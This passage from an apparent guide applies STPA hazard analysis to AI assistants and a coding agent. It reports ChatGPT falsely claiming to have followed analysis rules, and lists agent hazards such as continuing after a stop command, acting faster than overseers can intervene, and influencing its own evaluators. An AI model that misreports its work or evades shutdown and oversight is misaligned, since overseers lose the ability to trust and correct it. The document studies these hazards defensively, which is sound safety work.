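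Barrett and colleagues also distinguish active loss of control, in which the AI undermines its overseers, from passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing it meaningfully. The hazard above covers only a user who tries to stop the assistant, so the team would need another hazard for a user who approves every payment without reading it. That hazard could be "The assistant makes payments whose terms the account holder has not seen." The provider can prevent this state, although it can't make anyone read the terms carefully.

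### Turning hazards into constraints

As with the nuclear plant, the team turns each hazard into a constraint by inverting its condition. The table shows this for two of the assistant's hazards.

| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| A. The assistant gives health advice that does not fit the patient (death or injury) | The assistant must give only health advice that fits the patient (hazard A) |
| B. The assistant withholds health information that someone needs (death or injury; going without needed help) | The assistant must provide the health information that people need (hazard B) |

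No provider can guarantee that a language model will always satisfy the first constraint, so the team also needs a constraint on what must happen when it doesn't. For hazard A, this could be "If the assistant gives health advice that does not fit the patient, the provider must detect the error and act in time to prevent or limit injury."

This constraint is hard to meet because the parent may have closed the app before anyone notices the wrong dose. The designers need a way to discover bad advice after the assistant has given it and to reach the person who received it, but the constraint doesn't specify how.

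These constraints are still too general to test. Leveson and Thomas refine a hazard by asking what the system has to control to prevent it. To keep an aircraft from coming too close to objects on the ground, the system has to control deceleration, acceleration and steering. They derive ten sub-hazards from these, such as insufficient deceleration on landing. One resulting constraint requires the aircraft to decelerate within a certain number of seconds, and they leave the number blank for engineers to fill in.

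The same question divides hazard A into parts that clinicians and engineers can work on.

| What needs control | Sub-hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the patient | A1. The assistant gives a dose for a child whose weight it does not know | It must know a child's weight before giving a dose |
| | A2. The assistant applies what it remembers about one person to another | It must confirm who the patient is before using remembered details |
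| Choice of advice | A3. The assistant recommends more than the official maximum dose | It must keep every dose within the current official limit for that patient |
| Urgency | A4. The assistant recommends waiting when the symptoms call for emergency care | It must direct the user to emergency care as soon as they report a symptom on a list that clinicians set |
| Changes over time | A5. The assistant repeats earlier advice after the patient's condition has changed | It must reconsider its advice whenever the user reports a new symptom |

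Writing specific constraints also exposes conflicts between them. Suppose a parent writes at night that her daughter has an earache and a fever. She has the medicine, but she doesn't know her daughter's weight and has no scales. The constraint for A1 forbids the assistant from giving a dose, while the constraint for hazard B requires it to provide the information she needs.

If the official guidance also gives doses by age, the team has written A1 too strictly. The team can satisfy both constraints by changing the sub-hazard to "a child whose age and weight are both unknown". If the medicine's dose depends only on weight, the assistant can explain why it needs the weight and tell the parent where to get help at that hour. The child may still be in pain for longer, so somebody has to decide whether to accept that. The team should record the decision under both hazards.

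Rewording the hazards doesn't remove other conflicts. A nurse may need to know the lethal dose of a drug, and a suicidal user may claim to be a nurse. The team can't satisfy the constraint for hazard B for every nurse while keeping the figure from every suicidal user. It could reduce the conflict with a design such as a separate service for verified clinicians, but a nurse without access would still be refused.

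### Hazards written by language models

Writing hazards takes practice, so some teams have asked language models to do it. In an early trial that went badly, described in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*, Thomas (2024) gave ChatGPT the handbook he wrote with Leveson and asked it for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. Its first hazards included "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which names a component. When he told it to follow the required form, it gave a hazard that began with the word "satellite" but still described a component failure, in which the onboard processing unit fails to execute commands correctly.

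Human analysts had produced hazards such as a satellite entering an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, or exposing people to toxic emissions. ChatGPT produced two acceptable hazards after 22 prompts and about two hours. Thomas estimates that a motivated beginner needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method, another 10 to 20 minutes to do it, and at most three rounds of review.

He was more concerned that ChatGPT kept claiming to have followed the rules and that its mistakes would look reasonable to people without training. It also corrected only the exact words he objected to, so any mistake he missed would have stayed in the analysis.

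Thomas tested one system with simple prompts. He acknowledged that he had not tried specialised prompts, and he expected the tool to improve. His comparison also relies on typical times for beginners, not a group he tested alongside ChatGPT. Models have changed greatly since 2024, so his result is better evidence of which mistakes to look for than of how often a current model makes them.

Later results are mixed. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues report in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) that models completed STPA tasks "with a high degree of accuracy" when tested on analyses that engineers and researchers had built. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, studied a related hazard-analysis method on a small manufacturing case. A structured workflow that supplied the model with reference documents produced better hazards than an ordinary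 model and took less expert effort than traditional workshops, but its analysis was less complete than that of experts working alone.

Models seem to do worse without people. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, an older method for finding ways a process could deviate from its design. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios they produced were semantically valid. Under STPA, such deviations should not be treated as hazards, so this result doesn't transfer directly.

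*Who Analyses the Analyser?* used much newer models to run STPA on an AI-assisted safety tool and checked how many of the tool's 29 governing principles the models could recover from its design. A stronger pair of models recovered 26 and a weaker pair 15, which suggests that the choice of model matters. The researchers also report that an earlier jump in one coverage score disappeared when they repeated the test under controlled conditions.

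Those scores measure coverage of the principles, not whether each hazard meets Leveson and Thomas's three criteria. The tool's structure guarantees that the model considers every type of unsafe control action, but the model writes the losses and hazards freely. Automatic checks then look for problems such as vague language and missing links. Such a check could catch the word "unsafe", but it would probably miss a component failure worded as a state of the whole satellite.

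A model can still help by suggesting candidate hazards, as GPT-4o did for the assistant that recommends outdoor trails. The team should write its own list first, because reviewers who start from fifty plausible entries may spend their time correcting the wording and never notice that a hazard is missing. Someone who could write the hazards unaided should then check each candidate against the criteria.

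## Cutting the scope and recording what is left out

A team can review seven to ten hazards in an afternoon, but the later work grows quickly. In the third step of STPA, the team takes each control action, a command that one part of the system gives another, and checks four ways it could lead to a hazard. The results often depend on what people use the assistant for, so the team may have to repeat the checks for each kind of use. Few teams could finish such an analysis before the product changed, so most have to choose what to leave out.

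### How quickly the questions multiply

Suppose an assistant's control structure has 25 control actions, such as a filter blocking a reply, the assistant making a payment and a manager approving a new version. Suppose also that the team has sorted its description of use into 12 areas, such as health, school work and shopping. With these illustrative numbers, the calculation is:

25 control actions × 4 ways = 100 questions

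100 questions × 12 areas of use = 1,200 questions

The team would have to answer all 1,200 before it studied a single cause.

Some of these questions have the same answer in every area. If a manager approves a faulty version, the approval is unsafe in both the tax and medical areas. If 15 of the 25 actions are like this, the team can ask about them once (60 questions) and about the other 10 in each area (480 questions), or 540 in total. The team needs to ask about the filter separately in each area, because blocking a reply may be harmless when someone wants a birthday poem and dangerous when a parent describes a child who is struggling to breathe.

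Identifying causes adds far more work. Carlucci and colleagues analysed a coding agent with only seven control actions, which makes 28 questions. They found 22 unsafe control actions and, with help from a language model, about 250 loss scenarios, or roughly nine per question. At that rate, 1,200 questions would produce more than 10,000 scenarios. An engineer who spent ten minutes on each would need about a year.

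The number of hazards can also grow too large to handle during the first step, as it did for the trail-recommending assistant in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. The researchers merged its hazards into 50, designed controls for only three, and then examined a single control action, in which data scientists change the model or its instructions. They warn that such an analysis can quickly become unmanageable and feel like paperwork done for compliance.

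The three hazards they pursued were poor personalisation, no central place to monitor performance, and no way for users to withdraw consent. They give no reason for choosing these over the hazard of recommending trails in dangerous conditions, which could kill a hiker. The choice matters little in a demonstration, but somebody analysing a real product would need to justify it.

### Five ways to cut

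The table compares five cuts, using the same illustrative product.

| Cut | Questions left of 1,200 | What it saves | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| One use, such as children's medicines | 100 | Work on the other 11 areas | Effects on other uses that share the same filters or memory |
| One loss or hazard | Up to 1,200 | Following up answers that lead to other losses or hazards | Conflicts between losses |
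| A higher level of abstraction, with 8 broad control actions | 384 | Detail about each component | Poor handovers between people or components that the team has grouped together |
| One phase of the life cycle, such as live operation, with 10 of the actions | 480 | Work on training, release and withdrawal | Mismatches between one phase and the next |
| A reusable reference model | Up to 1,200, many already answered | Repeating other people's work | Whatever is different about this product, and anything the original analysts missed |

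Limiting the analysis to one use saves the most work and is the easiest cut to explain. This works well if each use has its own controls, but an assistant's uses usually share a model, filters and memory. A team that studies only children's medicines might recommend a stricter filter for questions about doses and never notice that it also blocks a farmer who asks how much wormer to give a sheep.

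Studies that demonstrate the method often follow a single loss or hazard. For example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) followed one of six losses and one of eighteen hazards. This saves less work than it seems to because, as Mylius explains, the team still needs a detailed control structure and has to check every control action against the chosen loss. It is also risky when reducing one loss can increase another, so a team that follows deaths from bad advice should also follow failure to help.

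Abstraction and a focus on one phase both make the control structure smaller. Abstraction can hide a problem inside a box on the diagram. An analysis of live operation usually takes the model as given, so analysts may never check whether filters tuned for the old model suit its replacement.

With a reference model, a team starts from someone else's analysis of a similar product. For example, a team with a retrieval-based tool could reuse the chain from query to harm in Charnetzki and Pomales's 2025 work on such tools. Mylius expects many parts of an analysis to carry over between products, and compares the idea to AUTOSAR, a set of standard interfaces that car makers share for their electronic controllers.

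A provider that borrows an analysis also adopts its assumptions, such as that users have a document to check answers against. If several providers start from the same reference model, they may all overlook the same hazard.

### What one study cut, and what the cuts removed

Carlucci and colleagues describe their cuts in unusual detail, so a reader can check how much each one saved. They reconstructed a generic developer from public material to test the methods, so their results are not findings about any company. A real developer could follow the same procedure with its own control structure and data. They include ordinary software faults, weak governance and security failures only if these plausibly contribute to people losing control of the agent's changes.

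They list six losses to the developer and leave society's losses to a separate level. Of the six, they concentrate on the loss of intellectual property, which Mylius had already studied, and the loss of human control over the company's infrastructure or code. They consider the loss of control the most distinctive danger of an agent that can edit the code, because it can build up without any dramatic failure.

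From the losses they derive eight hazards, which in plainer words are:

1. The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
2. The company adopts the agent's work without effective independent checks.
3. Critical monitoring data reach people only after automated tools have filtered them.
4. Safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy.
5. The agent has a task beyond what the company has validated it for.
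6. The agent acts faster than its overseers can detect problems and intervene.
7. The system under evaluation influences the criteria, tools or data that evaluators use.
8. Dependencies prevent a safe rollback or shutdown.

The main text follows hazard 4 through the rest of the method. One unsafe control action is that oversight staff shut the agent down only after it has produced dangerous output. Two possible causes are a slow internal procedure and a warning that arrives late or not at all. The appendices cover the other hazards.

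Concentrating on two losses did not shorten the list of hazards, because each of the eight traces to at least one of the two. Following hazard 4 alone would have removed only four of the 22 unsafe control actions, since the other 18 trace to it. Those four include an agent continuing to write code after a stop command and oversight staff never shutting down a model that is producing dangerous output.

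That last omission is odd, because shutting the model down too late traces to hazard 4. A reviewer could reasonably add the missing link, but a team that had cut its scope to hazard 4 would not have seen the entry. A team should therefore count and read the entries the cut would remove before choosing a hazard to follow.

Abstraction saved much more work. Elsewhere in the paper, Carlucci and colleagues use a related method to look for gaps in published safety frameworks, with a model of 15 controllers and 21 control relationships. For STPA, they reduced the company to three controllers (software engineers, safety and security oversight, and the agent) with seven control actions. At four questions each, that means 28 questions instead of the 84 that the larger model would require. They say they chose this level to keep the models tractable, and they describe the results as exploratory rather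 than exhaustive.

The more detailed model shows two gaps that the smaller one cannot, because the smaller one puts all of oversight in one box. The public documents name an executive who can authorise internal use of a language model before a full audit, but nobody who can pause or restrict that use. They also describe access controls and restricted environments without identifying who maintains the policies behind them.

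In the same paper, Carlucci and colleagues used a third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), to examine how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause trouble. With it, they found that when the company upgrades its model, the monitoring is still calibrated for the old one. An analysis of a single phase would miss this kind of problem.

They also report some of the ideas they dropped. They discarded one pattern because it was unrealistic under the safeguards they had assumed, and another because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They left resources that are always available out of the FRAM model, and give reviewers' time as an example. Yet they also find that as agents write more code, reviewers have to divide a fixed amount of attention among more of it. This finding is hard to reconcile with the omission, and readers can notice the problem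 only because they recorded what they left out.

### Would another team make the same cuts?

Deciding what counts as a controller and how to group scenarios takes judgement. Carlucci and colleagues therefore expect other analysts to get different results, and they offer their findings as one defensible application of each method. They also used one language model to propose scenarios and a separate instance to group them, and warn that this can skew which scenarios are considered.

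Teams that agree on a list of losses may still cut different ones. In Walsh and colleagues' drone exercise, the defenders and attackers listed the same four losses but ranked different ones first. If each team had kept only its top loss, they would have analysed different problems.

Experience probably affects the choice of abstraction most. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* reports that teaching people to model a control structure at a useful level of abstraction was a major challenge in a two-day workshop. A beginner may therefore draw every component, or reduce the whole company to two boxes, without realising that either choice changes what the analysis can find.

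A team can measure some of this variation for itself. Two analysts examine the same control actions separately and then compare their lists. Suppose one finds 40 unsafe control actions and the other finds 30, with 24 on both lists. The second analyst found 24 of the first one's 40, or 60%, so that person's 30 may be about 60% of the total:

30 ÷ 0.6 = 50

Together the analysts have found 46, which suggests that about four remain. This estimate assumes that the analysts miss things independently. Two people with the same training tend to miss the same things, so more than four probably remain. The estimate also covers only the scope they were both given. They could agree completely about children's medicines without either having looked at payments.

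### What small analyses have cost and found

Google tried STPA on the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, two engineers worked on the pilot part-time for five months. They found defects and judged that doing the analysis earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". If part-time means half-time, the pilot took five months' work for one person, a small amount for a company of Google's size.

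Mylius takes these figures from *STPA at Google*, a 2021 document by Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, who helped to develop the method. Elsewhere in his paper, he gives the benefit as four "other" major incidents, so it is unclear whether the four include an incident the engineers already had in mind. A larger concern is that the estimate comes from people with an interest in the method. It is also an untestable judgement about what would have happened otherwise.

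*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024), a later article about the company's site reliability engineers, gives a similar account but no figures for the pilot. It puts the effort at "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" and reports that these analyses found hundreds of scenarios before any of them led to an outage. This is also the company's own assessment, and it doesn't show how many of the scenarios would have happened.

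*STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an even smaller analysis, of a programme that selects generative-AI training material for an organisation's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, and the work took roughly 50 hours in total. They call the result accurate but not exhaustive. An assistant with millions of users can go wrong in many more ways than a training programme, so 50 hours is closer to the time needed for a first look than for a full analysis.

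Hong and colleagues, in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, argue for a lighter process in which a language model does much of the listing and developers make the judgements. They note that developers outside traditional safety-critical fields rarely do any hazard analysis, partly because they lack the time and expertise. If a light analysis isn't an option, such a team will often do none.

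Their approach makes it easy to list hazards but not to choose among them. Reading the trail assistant's original 1,159 hazards at one minute each would take about 19 hours. The researchers acknowledge that developers without safety training may do a more superficial analysis and rely too heavily on the model. A team using this approach should therefore reserve most of its time for deciding which hazards to keep.

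### False assurance and early defects

Critics can object that a narrow analysis gives false assurance. It looks complete because every constraint traces to a hazard and every hazard to a loss, but those links don't show which hazards the team never considered. The method's wording can add to this impression. Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe STPA as a way to find "all of the scenarios" in which one tool could violate one safety requirement. A manager preparing a launch might easily take that phrase to cover the whole product.

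Defects found early are real, even if the team has missed many others. Hong and colleagues examined only one control action in their last two steps, but still found that their own monitoring plan was naive, because they had proposed a dashboard without arranging for anyone to check it regularly or to keep checking it after too many false alarms. A developer can fix that without waiting for an analysis of the other 47 hazards.

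Falzone and Treynor Sloss give an example that supports both sides. Google has an automated tool that reduces a service's computing quota if the service consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the tool received a figure that greatly understated a critical service's usage, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. The system held the change for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified no one. When the change took effect, it caused a significant outage.

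In their STPA of this tool, the engineers asked when reducing a quota would be unsafe. A scenario with a wrong usage figure quickly stood out, because people had paid much more attention to the tool's calculations than to the measurements behind them. (The article leaves unclear whether this analysis came before the outage.) Examining one control action was enough to reveal a serious weakness. But the improvements were in other parts of the system, some of which had seemed unrelated, and a team that had limited its scope to the tool could have missed them.

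Narrow analyses are therefore worth doing, provided that the team claims only to have found and fixed particular defects. Mylius argues that, without a systematic method, nobody can be highly certain that they have found every significant risk. Applying a systematic method to only one use in twelve does not give that certainty either. He also argues that a company that already knows which hazards concern it most should concentrate on those instead of trying to cover everything. That is sensible, but the result then depends on how the company chose those hazards.

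For a general assistant, it is safest to cut the scope after the first step. The complete list of losses and hazards probably has fewer than twenty entries, so leaving some out saves very little work and affects every later step. The team can then make a coarse pass over the whole product, asking four questions about each of 8 broad control actions, and a detailed pass over the use with the most severe losses. In the illustrative product, the coarse pass takes 32 questions and the detailed pass takes 100, for a total of 132 instead of 1,200. Before adopting a fix, the team should check it against the complete list of losses so it has a chance to notice the farmer.

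The team can also test whether it cut too much by picking one of the 11 omitted areas at random and analysing it in full. If this reveals a serious hazard that the coarse pass missed, the other omitted areas may well contain more. Mylius suggests that companies try STPA in a small pilot and judge it by the new loss scenarios it finds, their severity and the cost. Such a pilot would show whether STPA adds anything to current practice, but the team would still need something like the random check to learn what its narrow scope had missed.

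### A record of exclusions

The team should write down whatever it leaves out beside its findings. The following record is for an imaginary team that analyzed only conversations about children's medicines in detail.

| What the team left out | Why | Who accepted it | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about law, tax and work | A wrong dose can kill a child within hours | Head of product | A complaint or legal claim from someone who relied on such an answer |
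| Disclosure of private facts | The privacy team is analysing it | Head of privacy | The privacy team cancels or narrows its analysis |
| Differences between the three safety filters | The team treated them as one control | Head of safety | The filters disagree about more than 1 message in 1,000 |
| Training of the model | The people who train it were not available | Chief technology officer | They become available, or the company replaces the model |
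| Hazards missing from the reference model | The team had only two weeks | Head of product | The product gains a feature that the reference model does not cover |

A reader should be able to dispute each reason for an exclusion. "Out of scope" is no use because it only restates that the team left something out. The reason should also show whether the team examined the item and judged it unimportant, gave it to somebody else, or never examined it. The entry on training, for instance, records that the right people were unavailable, so nobody can later cite it as a finding that the training was safe.

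The person who accepts an exclusion should have the authority to fund the missing work. An analyst can recommend leaving out the model's training but usually can't assign anyone to study it. If the people at risk are outside the company, someone who can speak for them should also see the record of the exclusion and be able to add an objection. The head of product might accept a gap in the analysis of tax questions more readily than an adviser who helps people with the debts that wrong answers cause.

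A condition for reopening an entry works only if somebody will notice when it is met. "If the risk increases" is too vague for anyone to know when to act. A condition based on how often the filters disagree is better, as long as the company measures that rate and a named person reads the result. Any change that calls for a new description of use should also reopen the exclusions it affects.

A record like this could also make it easy to hide awkward hazards, since an entry with a senior signature looks settled. To prevent this, each exclusion can expire after six months unless the person who accepted it signs again. If the head of product has renewed the entry on law, tax and work four times, the company has in effect decided to offer those uses without analysing them in detail, and it should write that in the record in those words.

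## A worked first step for a consumer assistant

Linden is an imaginary chat assistant, and the record below is an invented example of how a team could carry out the whole first step. No published analysis seems to have done this for such an open-ended product.

Anyone aged 13 or over in the United States or Britain can open a Linden account. Users type questions or send pictures, and Linden can search the web and remember earlier conversations. On adult accounts it can also buy things from online shops with a saved card. Parents can link a teenager's account to their own and receive alerts. One provider trains the model and runs the app. Its team is two safety engineers, a psychologist, a member of the support staff, and a youth worker from outside the company.

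### Boundary and assumptions

The team's first draft of the boundary was "Linden, the provider's staff, and the parents who supervise teenagers' accounts". Parents seemed to belong inside because they can set time limits and switch off the memory. But the support worker pointed out that many parents would never link an account and others would ignore the alerts. With parents inside the boundary, the team could have written a requirement that parents read every alert within an hour, which the provider cannot enforce.

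In the final version, the system consists of the provider's organisation and everything about Linden that the provider can change. This includes the model, its instructions and filters, the stored memories, and the connections to search and payment services, as well as the staff who answer complaints, handle safety reports and approve releases. The alerts are also inside the system, so the team can still write a hazard for alerts that arrive too late. Users, parents, shops, banks and the people users talk about are outside, and so is a web page until Linden fetches it.

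Seven assumptions describe the environment Linden has to handle. The team filled in the middle column after writing hazards H1 to H8.

| Assumption | Hazards that depend on it | Who checks it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A1. Some teenagers give a false date of birth and get adult accounts | H1, H4, H7 | Head of youth safety, from a yearly survey |
| A2. Some users are suicidal, psychotic or very isolated, and some of them talk to Linden every day | H2, H3 | Psychologist, from monthly counts |
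| A3. A few users want to injure, defraud or track down somebody | H5, H6 | Head of security, from blocked requests |
| A4. The person typing may not be the account holder | H6, H7 | Head of security, from reports of shared and stolen accounts |
| A5. Web pages may be wrong, out of date or written to mislead Linden | H1, H7 | Head of search, from tests with planted pages |
| A6. Shops and banks treat Linden's purchases as the account holder's own | H7 | Head of payments, from their published terms |
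| A7. Nobody else is watching the conversation | H2, H3, H4 | Head of youth safety, from the share of alerts that parents open |

A6 is the assumption most likely to surprise the provider's managers, who may expect a customer to get her money back if Linden buys the wrong thing. Thubron's *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* describes terms that the US retailer Target introduced in March 2026. If a customer lets a Gemini shopping agent act for her, Target treats the agent's purchases as authorised by her, although she can still return goods under the usual policy. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* reports that some banks also say a customer who authorised an AI system to buy things may have to pay even if the system misunderstood her.

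There are exceptions. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reports that American Express will cover eligible customers for charges caused by an agent's error. In *I'm a consumer rights expert*, Downes explains that British payment rules require active consent at the point of sale, but finds it unclear who is responsible if an assistant sends someone to a fraudulent retailer. The team therefore kept A6 as its worst case for both countries.

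A4 also matters more once money is involved. An identity-verification executive quoted in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* points out that a shop usually checks a customer's identity only when she sets up her login. Anyone who later gets into the account looks to the shop like the same customer.

### How people will use Linden

Linden has not launched, so the team had no conversations to sample. Instead, the team worked backward from what people could lose, then compared the result with the provider's planned advertisements, one of which shows a girl revising for an exam at midnight.

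| Use | Who is affected | What depends on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Homework and exams | The student | A grade |
| Health questions | The user, a child or another relative | Health, sometimes within hours |
| Rights, benefits and money | The user's household | A home, savings or a legal right |
| Trips, outings and shopping | The user and any companions | Money, or a wasted day |
| News and general facts | The user | Usually little |
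| Nightly talk about personal troubles | The user, friends and family | State of mind over months |
| Questions about a named person | Somebody who may have no account | Privacy, and sometimes safety |
| Forbidden but expected, such as scam messages, or sexual roleplay by teenagers | The user or a stranger | Money, health or safety |

Linden's memory connects these uses, and listing them in separate rows can hide that. If a woman asks a health question about pregnancy in March, Linden may suggest prams in June while her mother is reading over her shoulder. The health answer and the shopping suggestion could each be good on its own. The team added a note that anything a user says during one use may reappear in another, possibly in front of someone else.

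### Stakeholders and losses

The team listed the stakeholders and what each values. It filled in the last column after settling the losses, L1 to L7.

| Stakeholder | What they value | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Adult users | Health, money, privacy and useful answers | L1 to L7 |
| Teenage users | The same, and being able to ask what they cannot ask at home | L1 to L7 |
| Parents | Their child's safety, and a say in what the child reads | L1, L2; none for the second |
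| People whom users talk about or look up | Being left alone | L1, L5 |
| People a user might attack or defraud | Their lives and savings | L1, L4 |
| Users' friends and relatives | The user's company | L3 |
| Shops | Payments that customers do not dispute later | L4 |
| The provider's staff and owners | Income and a good name | None; recorded as an exclusion |

An early list of losses included "A teenager sees inappropriate content". Everyone on the team agreed with it until the youth worker asked what the teenager would lose. If Linden gives a 15-year-old a plan for starving herself, she could develop an eating disorder. If another 15-year-old asks whether it is normal to be attracted to other girls, her parents might call any frank answer inappropriate, but she could be worse off without one. The word "inappropriate" covered both cases, and an engineer would probably have built one filter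 for both.

The team deleted the entry because the list already covers the first girl's loss as a mental disorder (L2) and the second girl's as going without help she needs (L7). After the deletion, no loss on the list matched some parents' wish to decide what their children read. The youth worker thought that was right, but one of the engineers disagreed. The record includes both views and names the head of product as the person who decided.

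| Loss | Who could bear it | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| L1. A person dies or suffers a physical injury | Users and anyone else | 1 |
| L2. A person develops a mental disorder, or has one that gets worse or lasts longer | Users, and people whom users harass | 1 |
| L3. A person lastingly loses close relationships, or the ability to manage without Linden | Users, friends and relatives | 2 |
| L4. A person loses money, or owes money without having agreed to | Account holders, shops and fraud victims | 3 |
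| L5. Someone learns private facts about a person without that person's agreement | Users, and people they talk about or look up | 2, disputed |
| L6. A person loses a home, a job, a school place or a legal right | Users and their households | 2 |
| L7. A person goes without help that they needed | Users, and people they ask on behalf of | 3, or higher if another loss follows |

Each loss also has a note on its baseline and on how anyone would find out that it had occurred, as the wording test requires. For L7, the baseline is a good answer from Linden, and the provider would look for the loss by having experts review a sample of refusals. For L4, the provider would compare receipts with the user's instructions, so it has to keep those instructions. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* advises shoppers to keep their instructions too, because the record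 could help explain a disputed payment.

The tier for L5 is in dispute. The youth worker wanted the top tier because, if Linden reveals to a boy's family that he is gay, the boy can never make them forget it and may have to go on living with them. The engineers, who were thinking of a leaked shopping list, wanted a lower tier. Both were right about their own example, and the provider's head of privacy chose the middle tier for now.

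### Hazards and constraints

The rejected hazard was "Linden does not know the user's age". It describes a state of the system and looks reasonable for a product open to teenagers, but Leveson and Thomas exclude states that a system normally has to be in to do its job. Linden can explain algebra perfectly well without this information.

Preventing this state would also require the provider to check everybody's age. The provider would then hold identity documents for millions of people, which would create a new way for private facts to leak. It would also have to turn away people who have no documents. The team wrote hazard H4 for the situation in which age matters most. Elsewhere it treats an unknown age as a possible cause to examine in the fourth step of STPA. The provider may still decide to check ages, but the first step no longer commits it to that solution.

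| Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|
| H1. Linden gives advice about health, money or legal rights that does not fit the person it is for | Linden must give such advice only if it fits that person |
| H2. Linden carries on as normal after a user shows signs of planning to harm himself | Linden must change how it responds as soon as such signs appear |
| H3. Over repeated conversations, Linden keeps confirming a user's unfounded belief or encouraging a user to withdraw from other people | Linden must not strengthen such a belief or withdrawal over time |
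| H4. Linden holds a sexual or romantic conversation with someone under 18 | Linden must not hold such conversations with anyone under 18 |
| H5. Linden gives someone working help, which they could not easily have found elsewhere, to injure, defraud or track down another person | Linden must not add to anyone's ability to do these things |
| H6. Linden makes private facts about a person available to somebody that person has not agreed to tell | Linden must make private facts available only to people the person has agreed to tell |
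| H7. Linden spends or commits money on terms that the account holder has not accepted | Linden must spend or commit money only on terms the account holder has accepted |
| H8. Linden withholds help that a person needs, and offers no other way to get it in time | Linden must give that help or direct the person to someone who can give it in time |

An earlier wording of the last constraint ended with "unless this would be unsafe". The team removed the phrase because, with it included, every dispute about a refusal would have gone against the person asking. H8 can now conflict openly with H1 or H5, and somebody has to decide which takes priority.

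"Terms" in H7 also needs a definition, since a user may agree to buy a kettle without agreeing to the price. The team adopted the five details that a ConsumerAffairs article advises shoppers to check before they authorise an order: the seller, the exact item, the quantity, the total price and the payment method. The payment method is included because, according to the article, banks worry that agents may steer people toward methods with weaker protection.

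The constraints in the table only prevent hazards. Carlucci and colleagues write three for each hazard in their analysis of a coding agent: one to prevent it, one to return the system to a safe state if it occurs, and one to recover if losses follow. They describe the third kind as informal. For H7, the other two could be:

- If Linden has committed money on terms the account holder has not accepted, the provider must detect this and cancel the commitment before it becomes final.
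- If the account holder has lost money, the provider must restore it and stop Linden from making further purchases in the same way.

The second of these is expensive for the provider, which has to pay because, under A6, neither the shop nor the bank will. A team that had written only the preventive constraint might not have raised this cost with the finance department until the first complaint.

The following table links the hazards to the losses.

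| Hazard | L1 Death or injury | L2 Mental disorder | L3 Relationships, independence | L4 Money | L5 Private facts | L6 Home, job, rights | L7 No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1. Unsuitable advice | x | x | | x | | x | |
| H2. Ignored signs of self-harm | x | x | | | | | |
| H3. Belief or withdrawal | x | x | x | | | | |
| H4. Sexual or romantic talk with a minor | x | x | x | | | | |
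| H5. Help to hurt others | x | | | x | x | | |
| H6. Private facts | x | | | | x | x | |
| H7. Money | | | | x | | | |
| H8. Help withheld | x | x | | | | x | x |

An empty row would mean that a hazard leads to no loss anyone cares about, and an empty column would mean that the team listed a loss but forgot to look for ways it could happen. Neither occurs here. Only H8 leads to L7, so if someone deleted H8 to simplify the list, the team would stop looking for needless refusals. Seven of the eight hazards can lead to death or injury (L1), so L1 does little to show which hazard to work on first. The team needs to look at how short the path is from each hazard to that loss. A suicidal user may act within minutes of a bad reply, whereas a disclosed address leads to an injury only if someone goes there.

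### Exclusions

The record of exclusions takes the usual form. The head of product accepted all five entries, and each expires after six months.

| What the team left out | Reason | What would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's income and reputation | Almost every hazard could damage them, so they would not help to rank anything | An event that hurts the provider but matches no listed loss |
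| Children under 13 | Nobody on the team has worked with this age group, so it never examined them | Evidence that more than 1 account in 1,000 belongs to one |
| Voice conversations | The first version of Linden has none | A decision to add them |
| Energy use and copyright | Two other teams are analysing them | Either team stops |
| Damage to public debate | The team could not name a state that someone at the provider could prevent | A report that an assistant misled people about a public event |

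The second entry is the weakest because children under 13 will certainly try to use Linden, but it at least records that nobody has checked.

### Checking the record against incidents

A team can test its list by looking for the loss and the hazard that cover each of a set of real incidents. Someone who did not write the hazards should choose the incidents, because the writers tend to remember the ones they already had in mind.

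The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of harms and near harms from AI systems in use. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys the 109 entries added between February and April 2026, and Atherton's next roundup covers 148 more, added by the end of July. Five of the six incidents below come from the database, and the other comes from a news report. Several are allegations that no court has settled, but a plausible report is enough to test a list.

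| Incident | Reported by | Loss | Hazard | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Californian teenager died of an overdose in May 2025 after repeatedly seeking guidance on drug use, allegedly from ChatGPT | Atherton | L1 | H1 | Nothing |
| Grok disclosed an adult performer's legal name and birthdate in February 2026, allegedly contributing to harassment | Atherton | L5 | H6 | Nothing |
| An agent told to find its user a speaking slot at Davos secured one for $30,000, which he could not afford | CBS News | L4 | H7 | Nothing |
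| ChatGPT gave a couple the wrong closing time for a ropeway in Japan in September 2025, and they were stranded after a hike | AI Incident Database | L1, at worst | None | H1 is too narrow |
| OpenAI allegedly did not alert the police after ChatGPT flagged violent chats before a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 | Atherton | L1 | None | A hazard |
| Gemini and Grok identified an authentic photograph of graves from a strike on an Iranian school as unrelated disaster imagery in March 2026 | Atherton | None | None | A loss and a hazard |

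H7 covers the Davos case only because it refers to terms. The user, a technology company founder, had asked for a speaking slot and got one, so a hazard about unrequested purchases would not have covered it. The head of the company that made the agent told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict.

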